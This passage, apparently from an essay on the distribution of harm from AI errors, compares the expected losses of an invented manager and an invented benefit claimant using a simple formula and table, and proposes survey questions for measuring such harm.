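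Other evidence suggests the opposite. Adoption rises with income, and people who use AI more have more chances to meet its errors. In the *Work AI Index*, the heaviest users were about twice as likely as the lightest to clean up AI-assisted work every week. Managers receive more workslop than their staff do, and lawyers and consultants risk their careers when they sign an unchecked document. However, both surveys covered mainly office workers, so they can't show how often a cleaner or a care assistant deals with an AI error.

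The two sides partly disagree because they measure different things. Heavy users may meet more errors, while poorer people may lose more from each one and recover less. A person's expected loss is

expected loss = AI outputs they rely on × share that are wrong and uncaught × loss per error × share of the loss they can't recover

The table compares two invented people. Both face the same error rate of 2%.

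| | Manager | Benefit claimant |
|---|---|---|
| AI outputs they rely on each year | 500 | 2 |
| Expected errors each year | 10 | 0.04 |
| Loss per error | $100 | $5,000 |
| Share they can't recover | 50% | 90% |
| Expected loss each year | $500 | $180 |
| Annual income | $150,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected loss as a share of income | 0.3% | 0.9% |

The manager encounters 250 times as many errors and loses more money on average, but the claimant loses almost three times as large a share of a much smaller income. That share is an average. In most years the claimant loses nothing, but one wrong decision would cost $4,500, nearly a quarter of a year's income.

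Nobody has measured these quantities for a representative group of people, so we can't say who bears more of the harm overall. There is better evidence that people with little money find it harder to get an error corrected or to recover what they lost. But that evidence comes from only a few cases, and the clearest one involves ordinary software rather than AI.

Researchers could learn more by adding a few questions to surveys of AI use and including people who never use it. They could ask whether a document or decision produced with a computer's help had been wrong in the past year, what harm the mistake caused, and whether anyone corrected it. Many people wouldn't know. A patient who receives the wrong antibiotic because of an invented allergy may think the infection was just hard to treat.
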